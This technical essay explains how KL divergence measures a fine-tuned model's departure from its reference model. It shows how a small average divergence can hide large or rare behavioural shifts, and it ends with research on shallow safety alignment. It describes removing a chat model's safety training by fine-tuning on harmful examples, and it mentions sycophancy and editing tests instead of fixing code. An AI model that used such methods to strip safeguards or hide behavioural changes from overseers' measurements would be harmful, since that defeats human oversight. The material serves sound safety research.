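# How fine-tuning concentrates its changes on a few decisive tokens, and what a small KL divergence can hide

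## Measuring how far a trained model has moved from its reference model

Fine-tuning trains a general language model further so that it can act as an assistant or solve mathematics and programming problems. Developers often want the fine-tuned model to stay close to the version they started from. They usually measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every text the same probability and grows as their probabilities become more different. KL divergence is measured in nats and is reported per token in many training reports, where a token is the word or piece of a word that a model writes at one step.

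A per-token KL divergence can look tiny but add up to a large total over a whole response. An average of 0.005 nats per token is the divergence between a coin that lands heads 55% of the time and a fair coin. Over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 5 nats, which is enough for the trained model to always give a kind of response that the original model gave once in 148 tries. The same average could also come from a slight change of style on every line.

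### Policies, rewards and the penalty

A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a marker that ends the response. A model viewed as a rule for assigning these probabilities is called a *policy*. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The *reference model* is the model as it was before the training in question.

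In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model that predicts which responses people would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that checks the answer. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, for example, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) extract the final answer from a model's solution to a mathematics problem and compare it with the known answer.

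Either kind of training can include a *KL penalty*, a term that charges the policy for diverging from the reference model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the main reason for it in RLHF: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $r$ for the reward, training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right),$$

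where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the price of one nat in units of reward.

### The definition, and why the order matters

The KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the expected log-ratio of the probabilities that the two give to samples from $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

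With natural logarithms the result is in nats, and one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability.

Suppose a model must start its answer with "Yes" or "No". The reference model outputs "Yes" 10% of the time and the trained model 50%. Half of the trained model's samples are "Yes", with a log-ratio of $\ln(0.5/0.1)=1.609$. The other half are "No", with a log-ratio of $\ln(0.5/0.9)=-0.588$. The average is 0.511 nats. Swapping the two models, so that the samples come from the reference model, gives 0.368 nats.

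The gap between the two orders can be much larger than that. Suppose that training removes "Yes" altogether. With the trained model first, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.9)$, about 0.105 nats. With the reference model first, it is infinite, because the reference model sometimes produces an answer that has zero probability under the trained model. The penalty in the objective above puts the trained model first, so it is large when the trained model gives responses that the reference model would hardly ever give, and small when the trained model drops responses that the reference model did give. Training can therefore remove a habit that shows up in a tenth of all responses while adding only about a tenth of a nat to the divergence. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a paper on training chess models, uses the opposite order to force the policy to keep some probability on every move that the earlier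 model rated as promising.

(The labels are unreliable. Shah and colleagues use "reverse KL" for the standard penalty, trained model first. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use "reverse" for the other order. It is safer to check which model stands first.)

### From single tokens to whole responses

A response is a string of tokens, and there are far too many possible strings to sum over. The chain rule gets around this by splitting the divergence between whole responses (*total KL*) into divergences between next-token distributions (*per-token KL*). The derivation takes three lines. Both models generate token by token, so the probability of a response is a product:

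$$\pi(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t}).$$

The log of a ratio of products is a sum of log-ratios:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

Now average over responses from $\pi$. At a given prefix $y_{<t}$, the log-ratio averaged over the trained model's own next token is, by definition, the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions there. So

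$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\right)\right].$$

The identity is exact, and it also holds for responses of varying length as long as the end marker counts as a token, as it does in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025).

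Suppose the example has a second token. After "No", both models write a period or a comma with equal probability, so the divergence there is 0. After "Yes", the reference model still writes each half the time, but the trained model writes the period 90% of the time, a divergence of 0.368 nats. The opening token contributes 0.511 nats. The trained model writes "Yes" half the time, so the second token contributes $0.5\times0+0.5\times0.368=0.184$ nats, and the total is 0.695 nats. Computing the divergence over the four possible responses gives the same total.

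The formula weights the divergence at each position only by how often the trained model reaches that position. A nat of divergence at a punctuation mark therefore counts as much as a nat at a *decisive token*, meaning a token whose choice greatly changes the probability of the final outcome. Once the trained model has chosen a different decisive token, the rest of the response may add no divergence. In the example, the two models agree completely after "No". A long response can thus be quite unlike what the reference model would usually write and still show zero divergence at every token after the first, because the reference model would continue the same way from the same opening.

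### Why reported figures are hard to compare

Some reports sum the KL divergence over the tokens of a response, and others average it. The average falls as the response gets longer, even if the change in the model is the same. Suppose that training changes only the first token, which the reference model produced one time in 20 and the trained model always produces. The summed KL divergence is $\ln 20$, or about 3 nats. The average per token is 0.03 nats over 100 tokens, 0.003 over 1,000 tokens, and 0.0001 over a 30,000-token chain of reasoning.

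Dividing by length is a common convention. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the training algorithm GRPO, which scores each response against others to the same prompt, and its objective averages the KL term over the tokens of each response. (The reward term sits inside the same average, so the division does not by itself make divergence cheaper relative to reward at any one token. It does make the KL figure small.)

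A KL figure also depends on how it is averaged across responses. *Olmo 3* (2025) divides its training loss by all the tokens in a batch, to avoid a bias that comes from response length. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) compares that choice, which weights responses in proportion to their length, with averaging within each response first, which weights them equally. Both papers discuss losses, but the same arithmetic applies to KL. Suppose a batch has one response of 100 tokens with a total KL of 5 nats and one of 900 tokens with a total of zero. The divergence is 0.005 nats per token averaged over all tokens, 0.025 nats per token averaged by response, and 2.5 nats as a mean total per response.

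The measured divergence also depends on the estimator. At each position, one can compute the exact divergence over the full vocabulary or estimate it from only the token the policy drew. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the three usual single-sample estimates: k1 is the log-ratio, k2 is half its square, and k3 is $\rho-1-\ln\rho$, where $\rho$ is the reference model's probability for the drawn token divided by the policy's. Their values on the opening token of the example, where the true divergence is 0.511, are as follows.

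| Estimate | if the draw is "Yes" | if the draw is "No" | average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1.609 | −0.588 | 0.511 |
| k2 | 1.295 | 0.173 | 0.734 |
| k3 | 0.809 | 0.212 | 0.511 |

k1 is right on average but can be negative on a given draw, k2 is never negative but is off on average, and k3 is both right on average and never negative. *DeepSeekMath* uses k3, but it can be very inaccurate in practice. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, to write positive film reviews, then estimated its total KL from the reference model on 512 prompts, with 4,000 samples for each. The plain log-ratio gave 6.76, with a standard deviation of 0.16 when they used one sample per prompt. Exact full-vocabulary divergences along the sampled responses gave the same mean with a smaller deviation, 0.11. The k3 formula, applied to whole responses, gave 6.28 with a deviation of 2.54. The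 problem arose because the reference model readily wrote negative reviews and the tuned model almost never did, so $\rho$ was enormous whenever a negative review was sampled. Amini and colleagues attributed the shifted mean to numerical instability, since the estimate is unbiased in theory. Training code usually applies k3 token by token, where the ratios are less extreme, so this result is a warning about k3 rather than an example of its typical error.

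The chain rule also requires *on-policy* text, meaning text generated by the current policy. In the two-token example, the reference model generates "Yes" one time in ten. Measuring on its text instead lowers the sum of per-token divergences from 0.695 to 0.548, which is not the total KL in either order (the total with the reference model first is 0.419). According to the PyTorch documentation for *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the function's output estimates neither divergence when the tokens come from any other source. If training has made a rare opening common and most of the other changes come after that opening, the reference model's text will seldom include them, so the sum will tend to understate how far the model has moved.

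A milder version of the problem arises during training, where the samples often come from a slightly older copy of the policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's KL term omits the weight that would correct for this. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adds this weight, multiplying each token's KL estimate by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one.

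KL is also averaged over prompts. If a model's total KL from its reference is 5 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest, its mean over all prompts is 0.05 nats. If each response is 1,000 tokens long, the per-token average is 0.00005 nats.

Some training recipes periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, which resets the measured divergence to zero. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that $k$ rounds of training with such resets have the same optimal policy as a single round with a penalty $k$ times weaker. A small divergence from the latest reference model is therefore weak evidence that the policy is still close to the original reference model.

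### The penalty in use

RLHF has traditionally subtracted the KL penalty from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual setup, in which each token receives its own KL penalty and the reward model's score is added at the end of the response. GRPO instead adds the KL term directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The two placements are not equivalent, because training follows gradients, and a KL estimate that is right on average can still have a gradient that is wrong on average.

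Tang and Munos show that differentiating the plain log-ratio as a loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without pulling the policy toward the reference model. Differentiating k3 does pull the policy back, but it minimizes KL(reference‖policy) instead of the intended KL(policy‖reference). They also find that losses built token by token omit each token's effect on later divergence. If a token leads to text that is unlikely under the reference model, such a loss penalizes it only for how unlikely the token itself is.

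Shah and colleagues tested these variants by training two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Subtracting k1 from the reward, the only variant with a correct gradient, gave stable training and better-performing models. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at several penalty strengths, and with k3 in the reward, it collapsed. GRPO puts k3 in the loss, which was stable despite its biased gradient. A recipe's stated $\beta$ is therefore weak evidence of how close training kept the policy to the reference model.

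Even a correct penalty limits only the size of the change, not its direction, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) observes. Developers have varied in how large a change they accept. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on training language models, Lambert recounts that the first paper to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the KL and adjusted $\beta$ during training, raising it when the KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below. Runs with different random seeds therefore ended with about the same *KL budget*, the total KL that a policy uses or may use over a response. Developers later settled on a small fixed $\beta$.

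Many RLVR recipes now omit the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026) removes it "to accelerate RL improvement". *Every Step Evolves* (2025), which trains a trillion-parameter reasoning model, sets the coefficient to 0.0 in both reinforcement learning stages, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. Lambert attributes this partly to answer-checking programs being much harder to over-exploit than reward models. Another reason is that, in long tasks with tools, the problem developers try to prevent is the model drifting from the copy that generated its training samples, which requires other constraints.

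The trade-off remains, though. In TMax, a recipe Lambert helped write for agents that work in a command-line terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version leaves it out. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, uses a penalty only early in training. Without one, the policy's entropy (how widely it spreads its next-token probabilities) fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 training steps, and accuracy stopped improving early. With a penalty of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and none after that, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy kept rising.

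Developers can still measure the KL divergence after they stop penalizing it. Lambert shows a run of about a million episodes with no KL penalty ($\beta=0$), in which the reward climbs while the KL divergence from the reference model rises and then fluctuates.

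## How much behaviour a small KL divergence can change

Take any yes-or-no property of a response, such as being in French or editing the tests instead of fixing the program. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the reference model's responses to a prompt have the property, and a fraction $q$ of the trained model's do. Then $p$ and $q$ determine the trained model's minimum total KL from the reference model on that prompt, which is often low. A behaviour can go from 1% of responses to 99% with a total KL of as little as 4.50 nats, or 0.0045 nats per token over a 1,000-token response.

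### The minimum price of a behaviour

The minimum follows from the same chain rule that splits a response into tokens. Imagine drawing a response in two steps: first its kind ($A$ if it has the property, $B$ if not), then a particular response of that kind. The total KL is the divergence of the first step plus the average divergence of the second:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}+q\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_A\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref},A})+(1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_B\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref},B}),$$

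where $\pi_A$ is the trained model's distribution over responses of kind $A$, and so on. A KL divergence is never negative, so the last two terms can only add to the total. Dropping them leaves a lower bound, the *binary KL*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;\mathrm{kl}(q,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, derive the same bound from the data-processing inequality, the fact that summarising data never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. They also show that the binary KL between two average rates is at most the average of the total KLs, so the bound also holds for rates measured over a whole set of prompts.

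A policy can attain the minimum by multiplying the reference probability of every response with the property by $q/p$, and that of every other response by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. This leaves the relative probabilities within each kind unchanged, so the last two terms vanish. The optimal policy in KL-penalised training has this form when the reward depends only on the kind of response. That policy (the Gibbs policy) multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, as *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) points out. Real training usually changes the relative probabilities within each kind too, so its KL divergence tends to exceed the minimum.

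Here is the minimum in nats for some typical changes:

| Rate under the reference | raised to 10% | raised to 50% | raised to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | 1.61 | 4.50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.76 | 6.78 |
| 1 in a million | 1.06 | 6.21 | 13.62 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.75 | 9.67 | 20.46 |

The KL divergence needed to make a rare behaviour common grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. If the reference model shows a behaviour once in a billion responses, raising it to 50% takes about 9.7 nats, six times as much as for a behaviour it shows once in a hundred.

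*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the bound to mathematics problems that a model solves about once in $N$ attempts. It advises against training on solutions that turn up only after many samples, because the bound grows with $\ln N$ and larger shifts make training less stable. That may be right about stability, but raising the success rate to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 2.2 nats if the model solved the problem once in 16 attempts and 3.4 if it solved it once in 64, so a fourfold difference in rarity adds only 1.2 nats to the minimum.

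Best-of-$n$ sampling, a common way of improving answers without training, is a useful comparison for these divergences. It draws $n$ responses from the reference model, scores each with a reward function and returns the best. Its KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Many papers have given this bound as the exact value. With two equally likely outcomes, one of them preferred, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the bound grows without limit as $n$ increases. For $n=100$ the bound is $\ln 100-0.99$, or about 3.6 nats. If the reward only distinguishes a kind of response that makes up 1% of samples, and ties are broken at random, the best of 100 is of that kind 63% of the time and the true divergence is 2.3 nats.

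Best-of-$n$ sampling and ideal KL-penalised training both reweight the reference model's responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when each method makes a yes-or-no behaviour more or less common, using the example of a model agreeing with a user's false belief. Under the optimal KL-penalised policy, agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher over agreeing responses than over the others. When $\beta$ is small, the exponential gives great weight to the highest rewards, so a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can make agreement more common even if agreeing responses score worse on average.

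Training may not find a behaviour even when learning it would require only a small KL divergence. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but a player whose key has failed twice should try a hammer. When the training games showed that switch in 1 of 232 such decisions or fewer, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned it. Raising the probability of the switch from 1 in 232 to 99% would have required a KL divergence of only 5.3 nats at that decision, and training had no KL penalty. The models tried the hammer too rarely for training to reward it. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch. A developer can use the binary KL to work out which changes are possible at a measured divergence, but not how likely they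 are.

### Why the divergence falls on a few tokens

The minimum KL divergence needed for a given change in behaviour applies to a whole response. To see which tokens contribute to it, suppose that the reference model is a mixture of strategies, where strategy $i$ has weight $w_i$ and its own distribution $P_i$ over responses. Training changes the weights to $v_i$ and leaves the strategies alone. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model as a mixture of this kind, with components that might correspond to different sources of training text.

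The text written so far is evidence about which strategy is in use. By Bayes' rule, after a prefix $y_{<t}$ the weight of strategy $i$ is proportional to $w_iP_i(y_{<t})$ in the reference model and to $v_iP_i(y_{<t})$ in the trained one. Each model's next-token distribution is the average of the strategies' next-token distributions, weighted by these updated weights. The two models' next-token distributions can therefore differ only if their updated weights differ and the strategies predict different next-token distributions.

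The chain rule makes this exact. Consider the strategy and the first $t$ tokens together, and compute their joint divergence in two orders. Taking the strategy first gives $\mathrm{KL}(v\,\|\,w)$, and the text adds nothing, because both models write the same way once the strategy is fixed. Taking the text first gives the divergence over the tokens plus whatever disagreement about the strategy remains after reading them. The two results must be equal, so

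$$\text{KL over the first } t \text{ tokens}=\mathrm{KL}(v\,\|\,w)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(v(\cdot\mid y_{\le t})\,\|\,w(\cdot\mid y_{\le t})\right)\right].$$

In other words, divergence accumulates exactly as fast as the text gives the strategy away.

Suppose a model can solve a mathematics problem step by step using one of two strategies. The careful strategy checks half of the steps, chosen at random, and the hasty strategy checks none. The text is otherwise the same. The reference model uses the hasty strategy 1% of the time and the trained model uses it 99% of the time, so $\mathrm{KL}(v\,\|\,w)$ is 4.50 nats.

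Suppose first that every response opens with a word that shows its strategy, such as "Carefully" or "Quickly". Then all 4.50 nats come from that word, because after "Quickly" the reference model responds just as hastily as the trained model.

Without the announcement, the strategy becomes clear gradually. The only informative tokens are those at the end of a step, where the response either starts a check or moves on. A single check proves that the strategy is careful, while each unchecked step doubles the odds that it is hasty.

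| Steps completed | Chance of "hasty" under the reference, if no step had a check | KL so far (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 2 | 4% | 1.30 |
| 4 | 14% | 2.56 |
| 6 | 39% | 3.58 |
| 8 | 72% | 4.18 |
| 10 | 91% | 4.41 |

Early on, each of these tokens adds about 0.65 nats to the divergence. The divergence per step then shrinks as the reference model also becomes less likely to produce a check. If each step is 50 tokens long, ten of the first 500 tokens account for all of the divergence up to that point, and later tokens add little.

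The strategy may also never show in the text. Suppose all the measured problems are so short that even the careful strategy would not check anything. The two strategies then produce the same text, and the total KL is zero even though the weight of one has gone from 1% to 99%. The same applies to two goals that lead to the same text on every measured prompt. If the strategies' weights are shared across problems, the change will appear on longer problems, but only when someone measures those.

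Any distribution can be split into components, so the substantive assumption in this picture is that training changes only their weights. The chest puzzles give one test of how well the picture fits real models. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues had a scripted player generate the training games, switching tools with a probability equal to its Bayesian belief that the rule had changed. For a rule that changes 5% of the time, that belief is 21% after one failure and 57% after two, and the models chose the new tool 22% and 56% of the time. So small models can track evidence about a hidden cause very well, at least when the training data shows them how.

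Reinforcement learning then moved those figures to 10% and 77%. Changing the weight of "the rule has changed" would have moved both in the same direction, so that two-part mixture cannot describe what training did. A finer mixture, with a separate strategy for each number of failures before switching, could describe it. But the mixture account is so flexible that it explains little unless someone specifies the strategies in advance.

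*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to doing that. They pretrained models from scratch on several mathematics datasets, each with a recognisable format, and then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. In one run, a model with 150 million parameters initially wrote 28% of its solutions in the format of the TinyGSM dataset and 62% in another. Within one pass through the training problems, it wrote almost everything in the TinyGSM format. That switch requires a KL divergence of at least $\ln(1/0.28)$, about 1.3 nats per response. The training also did more than reweight the formats. When they pretrained a model on TinyGSM alone, reinforcement learning still changed details within the format, such as which quotation marks the model used, and such changes add to the divergence.

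Raising the KL coefficient $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.01 kept some solutions in a different format, but the model still preferred TinyGSM. Theory suggests that penalties of this size do little to stop such a switch. If a model has two strategies and starts out using the better-rewarded one 28% of the time, the optimal policy under the standard penalty uses it 99% of the time once its average reward is $5.5\beta$ higher than the other's. With $\beta = 0.001$ and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, that gap is 0.0055. Reversing the order of the KL divergence guards better against losing a strategy, but *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the policy can still collapse almost entirely onto one. By its formula, the gap needed in this example is $72\beta$, or 0.072 at the same coefficient.

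### Choices made once and choices made again and again

The hasty strategy required only a small KL divergence because the reference model continues with it once the text has begun that way. With other behaviours, earlier choices don't make later ones more likely. Suppose that at each of 20 points in a response the reference model makes some choice 1% of the time, whatever it chose before. Raising that to 99% at every point produces a KL divergence of $20\times4.50$, or 90 nats.

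Most behaviours fall somewhere in between. Let $s$ be the probability that the reference model makes the choice again after making it every time so far. If the trained model makes the choice all $k$ times and changes nothing else, its total KL is

$$\ln\frac{1}{p}+(k-1)\ln\frac{1}{s}.$$

With $p$ at 1% and $k$ at 20, the total KL divergence is 4.6 nats if the reference model always continues ($s=1$), 6.6 if it continues 90% of the time, 17.8 if it continues half the time, and 92 if each choice is independent of the earlier ones. Writing in a different language adds little KL divergence, because a model shown a paragraph of French will nearly always continue in French. A line of reasoning that the reference model would tend to correct adds much more, because the trained model has to depart from the reference at every point where a correction was likely.

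Small changes of style can also produce a large KL divergence, because the divergence adds up across positions. Raising a filler word's probability from 1% to 2% adds 0.0039 nats at one position. If the same change applies at each of 1,000 positions, the total is 3.9 nats, not much less than the divergence from going from almost always careful to almost always hasty. The two changes would look about the same in a training report, and a reader would need the KL at each position to tell them apart.

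### A small average can hide a large maximum

The total KL weights the divergence at each position by how often the model reaches it, so the total can be small even when the divergence in a rare situation is very large. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise for a slightly different pair of models, the policy in training and the copy that generates its samples. Proposition 3.10 states that no function of the total KL bounds the largest per-token KL for every pair of policies.

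A single example proves this. Suppose one context occurs with probability $p$, and the divergence is 1 nat there and zero everywhere else. The maximum divergence is then 1 nat, while the total is $p$ nats, which can be arbitrarily small.

This example shows that the maximum need not shrink with the total, but it doesn't rule out a constant bound of 1. To rule out any bound that depends only on the total, let the rare context have divergence $M$ and probability $0.01/M$. The total is then 0.01 nats for every $M$, while the maximum grows without limit as $M$ increases. Li and colleagues compute KL with the sampling copy first, but the example works in either order. To address this problem, they discard any sampled response in which even one token exceeds a set limit.

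The same thing can happen across prompts. Suppose a trained model is identical to its reference on all but one prompt in 10,000, and on that prompt it always gives a response that the reference model would give once in a billion tries. The total KL on that prompt is 20.7 nats, but the mean over all prompts is only 0.0021 nats. For 1,000-token responses, that is about two millionths of a nat per token, well below anything a developer would worry about. A developer who estimated the KL from 1,000 randomly chosen prompts would have a 90% chance of missing the affected prompt and measuring zero.

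### What a small total KL rules out

A small enough total does give a real guarantee. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality bounds it by the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

If the total KL on a prompt is 0.02 nats, no property of the response can become more or less common by more than 10 percentage points. At 0.0002 nats, the limit is 1 point. The limit applies to every property, including those nobody thought to test for, and to the average of any score between 0 and 1.

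Pinsker's inequality uses the total KL divergence over a response, not the average per token. For it to guarantee that every property of a 1,000-token response stays within 10 points, the average must be at most 0.00002 nats per token. At a total of 5 nats, the inequality gives no useful limit, because its limit reaches 100 points at 2 nats. Li and colleagues discuss responses of 4,096 tokens with at most 0.0001 nats at any one token. The total can still reach 0.41 nats, which allows a change of up to 45 points.

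This matters for arguments that fine-tuning has preserved what a model knows. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) shows that the optimal KL-penalised policy has a total KL of at most $\Delta r/\beta$, where $\Delta r$ is the gain in average reward. It then uses Pinsker's inequality to conclude that the model's stored knowledge changes little, assuming that this knowledge depends smoothly on the model's answers. The argument is valid for the optimal policy, though the paper notes that a trained model can overshoot it. But the two bounds together limit the change in an answer's probability to less than 100 percentage points only if $\beta$ is more than half the reward gain. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the gain would have to be under 0.2.

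Above 2 nats, one can use the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which the statistics paper *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) states as $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$. This bound stays below 1 for any finite KL, but at 5 nats it still allows a change of 99.7 percentage points. The binary KL gives a tighter bound when the reference rate is known. At 5 nats, a behaviour that starts at 1 in 1,000 responses can reach at most about 80% of them, and one that starts at 1 in a billion can reach at most about 27%.

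Pinsker's inequality is a looser form of the binary bound, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains, and the gap is widest for rare events. Suppose the total KL is 0.02 nats and the reference model shows some behaviour once in a million responses. Pinsker's inequality limits the fine-tuned model's rate to 10%, while the binary bound limits it to 0.29%. Even under the tighter limit, a model that answers a million such prompts a day could go from showing the behaviour about once a day to about 2,900 times a day.

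## Safety training and the first tokens of a response

Safety training teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests, usually through fine-tuning on example refusals and reinforcement learning from human preferences. A refusal is usually recognizable from its first few words. If training mainly makes refusals more common, most of the KL divergence should fall on those words, just as it fell on "Quickly", the word that signaled the hasty strategy.

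Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found roughly this pattern. They used the term *shallow safety alignment* for safety training that changes the model's distribution mainly over the first few output tokens. A model trained this way refuses when a user asks directly for something harmful. But if its response begins without a refusal, for whatever reason, it often continues much as it would have without safety training.

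### What a refusal opening does to an untrained model

Qi and colleagues tested two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, and their base models, which had learned to predict text but had no safety training, on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each response for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The Llama chat model gave no harmful responses, and 2.1% of the Gemma chat model's responses were harmful. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable".

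The base models gave harmful responses to most of the requests. Qi and colleagues then supplied the first words of a refusal and let the base models continue. The last column below shows the smallest KL divergence that could bring Llama's remaining harmful responses to zero, calculated with the binary bound from the previous section.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base, harmful | Gemma-7B base, harmful | Minimum KL to reach zero, Llama (nats) |
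|---|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% | 1.16 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% | 0.16 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% | 0.08 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.02 |

So the base models could already finish a refusal once someone had started it. This isn't surprising, since people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they were asked. Safety training could therefore produce a model that passes this test by changing only the opening. For Llama, the change would need at least 1.2 nats. That minimum averages less than 0.004 nats per token over a refusal of 325 tokens, the length of one example in the paper.

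The 1.2 nats figure is rough. Qi and colleagues formatted requests differently for the base and chat models, because base models have not learned the chat format, and this may explain some of the gap in harmful responses. They also sampled only from the most likely next tokens, so a measured rate of 0% does not rule out a small probability of harm under the full distribution, which KL divergence is calculated from.

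Actual safety training probably produced a larger KL divergence than the minimum, because it also standardised the wording. Suppose the Llama base model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 1% of the requests. Raising that to 96% would take at least 4.3 nats, even though the base model already responded acceptably to almost a third of the requests using different wording.

### Little change later, or little budget spent later?

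The paper's best-known result is a curve of KL divergence by token position. To produce it, Qi and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards removed write a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. They ran the chat and base models over these answers and computed the KL divergence of the chat model's next-token distribution from the base model's at each position. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. They concluded that most of the KL divergence from safety training is concentrated in those first tokens.

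It may well do so, but this curve is not the right evidence for it, because the chat models would almost never write these answers. The chain rule weights the divergence at each position by how often the trained model reaches it. Suppose a chat model starts a harmful answer once in 1,000 responses, and its divergence from the base model over the rest of that answer adds up to 200 nats. This would add only 0.2 nats to the on-policy KL, so that total barely depends on the height of the later part of the curve.

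The curve shows that safety training changed little about how the model continues a harmful answer. How much of the total KL divergence falls on later tokens depends instead on the refusals that the chat model actually writes. The table above suggests that the later tokens of a refusal needed very little divergence to keep the response harmless. Training may still have added a lot of divergence there by changing wording and format, since small changes of style add up over hundreds of tokens.

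*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests, the divergence between the chat and base models is about 1.8 at the start of the response and falls to about 0.5 later on. Even with this early peak, the later tokens can contribute most of the total divergence. If the first five tokens had a divergence of 1.8 nats each and the next 100 had 0.5 each, the opening would contribute 9 nats and the rest of the response 50.

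A different experiment by Qi and colleagues gives better evidence of how the KL divergence is distributed across tokens. They removed Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Six gradient steps raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%, which requires a KL divergence of at least 3.3 nats. This time they measured divergence from the original chat model on text that the fine-tuned model had written, so the values at each position are parts of the total KL. The first few tokens again had much higher divergence than the later ones.

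They also tested whether the early tokens cause the change in behaviour. They modified the fine-tuning loss so that it stops pushing up a token's probability once that probability is far enough above its original value, and they could set the strictness of this limit separately for each position. After fine-tuning on the same 100 harmful examples, the results for Llama were:

| Limit on change during fine-tuning | Harmful responses |
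|---|---|
| none | 88.9% |
| weak at every position | 86.2% |
| strong on the first five tokens, weak afterwards | 4.6% |
| strong at every position | 0.5% |

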